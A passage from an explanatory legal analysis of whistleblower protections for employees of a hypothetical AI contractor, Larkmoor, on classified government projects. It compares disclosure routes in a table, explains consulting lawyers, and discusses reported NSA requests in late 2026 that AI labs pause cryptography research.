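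The one narrow exception is that federal labor law protects employees below management who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, which can include speaking to the press. Engineers who complained to a reporter that exhausted monitoring staff were working double shifts might be protected. A warning about what the model could do to the public usually wouldn't be, because it isn't about the employees' own working conditions.

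Going to the press can also weaken protection the employee already had. Suppose they reported the breach to the attorney general in March and spoke to a newspaper in April, and Larkmoor fired them in May. Larkmoor will say it fired them for the interview, and the fact that the interview violated their confidentiality agreement is strong evidence that it would have done so even without the report.

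### The six disclosures compared

The table separates classified from unclassified versions of the same disclosure wherever the answer changes.

| Disclosure | Lawful? | Protected, and by which law? | Remedy | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA-project engineer tells the NSA's inspector general | Yes, by approved means to someone with the right access | Yes: section 3234 for the job and 3341(j) for the clearance; probably section 1102.5; SB 53 if a covered employee | Federal officials can't order the lab to act; state law may allow a lawsuit | Whether a state claim survives the state secrets privilege or a lost clearance |
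| Army-project engineer gives a member of Congress classified details | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably none | Whether being on section 4701's list is enough |
| Army-project engineer gives the member an unclassified account | Yes | Probably: section 4701 | Reinstatement, damages, jury trial | Whether the breach "relates to" the contract; the type of agreement |
| Cleared engineer puts classified details in the anonymous channel or tells an uncleared safety lead | No | Probably not | Probably none | Little |
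| The same engineer reports internally without classified details | Yes | Yes: section 1102.5 for lawbreaking; SB 53, 3234 or 4701 depending on the job and recipient | Varies; a lawsuit under all but section 3234 | Proving that the company knew who reported |
| Employee tells California's attorney general, without classified details | Yes | Yes: section 1102.5; SB 53 if a covered employee | Damages and reinstatement; a quick court order under SB 53 | Whether the framework covers government work; whether the report is truly unclassified |
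| Independent red-teamer reports the commercial model to the state | Yes under secrecy law, though it may breach a contract | Mostly not | A defense to trade secret claims if reporting a suspected violation | Whether the red-teamer is legally an employee |
| Former employee tells an inspector general about the classified trial | Yes, by approved means | Little | Few remedies for a bad reference or lost equity | Whether an exit agreement is enforceable |
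| Anyone gives a journalist classified details | No | No | None | Little |
| Anyone tells a journalist about the breach without classified details | Usually, though it may breach a contract or a duty of review | No, apart from some group complaints about working conditions | Usually none | Whether labor law applies |

### Consulting a lawyer

Employees in any of these positions would benefit from seeing a lawyer before they report, but being a lawyer doesn't make someone an authorized recipient of classified information. Attorney-client privilege limits who can force a lawyer to reveal what a client said. It doesn't permit the client to disclose classified information to the lawyer. An engineer who describes the trial to an uncleared lawyer makes the same kind of unlawful disclosure as one who describes it to a neighbor.

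Most of what a lawyer needs is unclassified. The engineer can say that they hold a clearance, work for a contractor and want to report a safety problem. They can bring their employment contract, job description, old performance reviews and blank copies of the secrecy forms they signed. If the customer's identity is public, they can say whether it is an intelligence agency, which determines the applicable law. If the customer is secret, the lawyer can explain the rules for both kinds of contract and let the engineer work out which apply. The lawyer can then advise on whom to approach and in what order without learning what the model did.

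A careful lawyer sets limits before the client starts talking. They tell the client not to bring work documents or use a work phone, and they stop any answer that drifts toward the project. They don't ask the client to confirm a news report. If something classified slips out, the lawyer's notes may become classified, and the government may want the notebook or the laptop. A chronology helps if the client writes it using only unclassified facts: the date of the report, the office that received it, and what the manager did next.

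Sometimes the lawyer needs the classified information, for instance to argue that the engineer's belief was reasonable. The engineer or the lawyer must then ask the agency to approve access, even if the lawyer already holds a clearance from other work. The agency, which is often the party accused, may refuse. The government can also revoke a lawyer's clearance, so a client's choice of lawyer depends partly on the government. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, who has represented intelligence whistleblowers for decades. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December.

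Larkmoor's lawyers may have the right clearances, and telling them may be lawful if they work on the program. But they represent the company, which can share what the engineer told them with the managers concerned. Inspectors general have staff who explain whistleblower rights and can arrange a secure conversation, though they can't act as the engineer's lawyer either.

Company secrets are easier to discuss, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects confidential reports to a lawyer. So the engineer may show a lawyer Larkmoor's confidential test results for the commercial model, but not the Army's results for the same model. An employee suing over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can also use trade secrets in court if the filing is sealed.

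### The cryptography pause of December 2026

The six examples assume that an employee can tell classified information from unclassified. Events in late 2026 made that harder. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

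The statement doesn't mention a pause in research, but several reports do. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a report that the NSA asked both labs to stop and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, adds that Google also paused and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked the labs to pause but that it is unclear whether all of them did. All three rely on unnamed sources.

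Suppose a mathematician at Larkmoor, who has never held a clearance, uses the company's unreleased model to find a similar weakness. The NSA asks Larkmoor to keep quiet, and Larkmoor agrees. The mathematician thinks hospitals and banks should hear about it now. What law stops the mathematician from telling them?

The finding is probably not classified, because Larkmoor made it with its own money and its own model. Asking a company to pause doesn't change that. But related information can be classified. If an NSA official tells the Larkmoor team which government systems use the weak cipher, that information may well be classified. If the NSA then pays for a follow-up study, it can classify the results. Someone who joins a small team working closely with the agency could soon know both classified and unclassified facts and have trouble keeping them apart.

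The mathematician's contract with Larkmoor is therefore the most obvious restriction. The company can treat the weakness as a trade secret and fire or sue anyone who reveals it. The NSA's request binds the mathematician mainly because Larkmoor chose to make it an instruction.

Criminal secrecy law is less clear. Section 798, the statute on codes and ciphers, has its own definition of classified information, which covers information that a US agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for reasons of national security. The definition doesn't mention ownership. If the NSA formally designated the finding, and the government itself used the cipher, a prosecutor could try to apply section 798 to the mathematician. The defense would answer that Congress was protecting the government's secrets, and that an agency can't make a private person's mathematics secret by labeling it.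 The First Amendment would support that answer. The Espionage Act fits less well because courts have generally applied it to information the government itself keeps closely held, though the government and the companies are now guarding these findings together.

Export rules might also apply. They can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even inside a San Francisco office. They generally don't cover published research, so the mathematician might be freer to publish the weakness than to explain it to a foreign coworker. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the export rules that kept him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

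The other law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order secrecy for an invention described in a patent application, even if no public money funded the invention. In 1978 the NSA obtained such an order against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had applied to patent a cipher device. The government withdrew the order after protests. Larkmoor can avoid the act by not applying for a patent.

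The whistleblower laws don't clearly cover this case. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model does, which leaves out a flaw in a cipher, and section 1102.5 applies only to violations of law. Section 4701 covers dangers to public safety, but its exclusion for intelligence activities probably applies, because Larkmoor has an NSA contract and the complaint would be about the NSA's request.

Section 3234 is more promising, because it covers the mathematician even without a clearance or a role in the NSA contract. If the mathematician believes withholding the finding from hospitals is mismanagement or an abuse of authority, they can tell the NSA's inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee. Because the finding isn't classified, they wouldn't have to wait for the urgent-concern procedure. Larkmoor could object that a disclosure in breach of contract isn't "lawful", and no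 court appears to have decided this. The section doesn't protect a call to the hospitals.

There is a good case for delaying disclosure. Attackers could exploit a published weakness long before hospitals replaced their systems, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's opposing view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

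However, informal secrecy puts employees at a particular disadvantage. A person who thinks the government has wrongly classified something can challenge the decision, and the recipient of a formal order can usually ask a court to review it. The mathematician has only a manager's instruction and perhaps a secondhand account of what the NSA wanted, and may not know whether the agency asked for three weeks of silence or three years.

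The NSA may replace the request with firmer measures. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a requirement that it see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance would let the mathematician discuss the classified side of the problem with the NSA, but it would also bring a lifelong secrecy agreement and possibly a duty to submit future papers for review. Before signing, the mathematician should ask for a written list of what they already know that the government considers unclassified. Without one, it could be very hard to show later that the discovery was Larkmoor's and not the government's.
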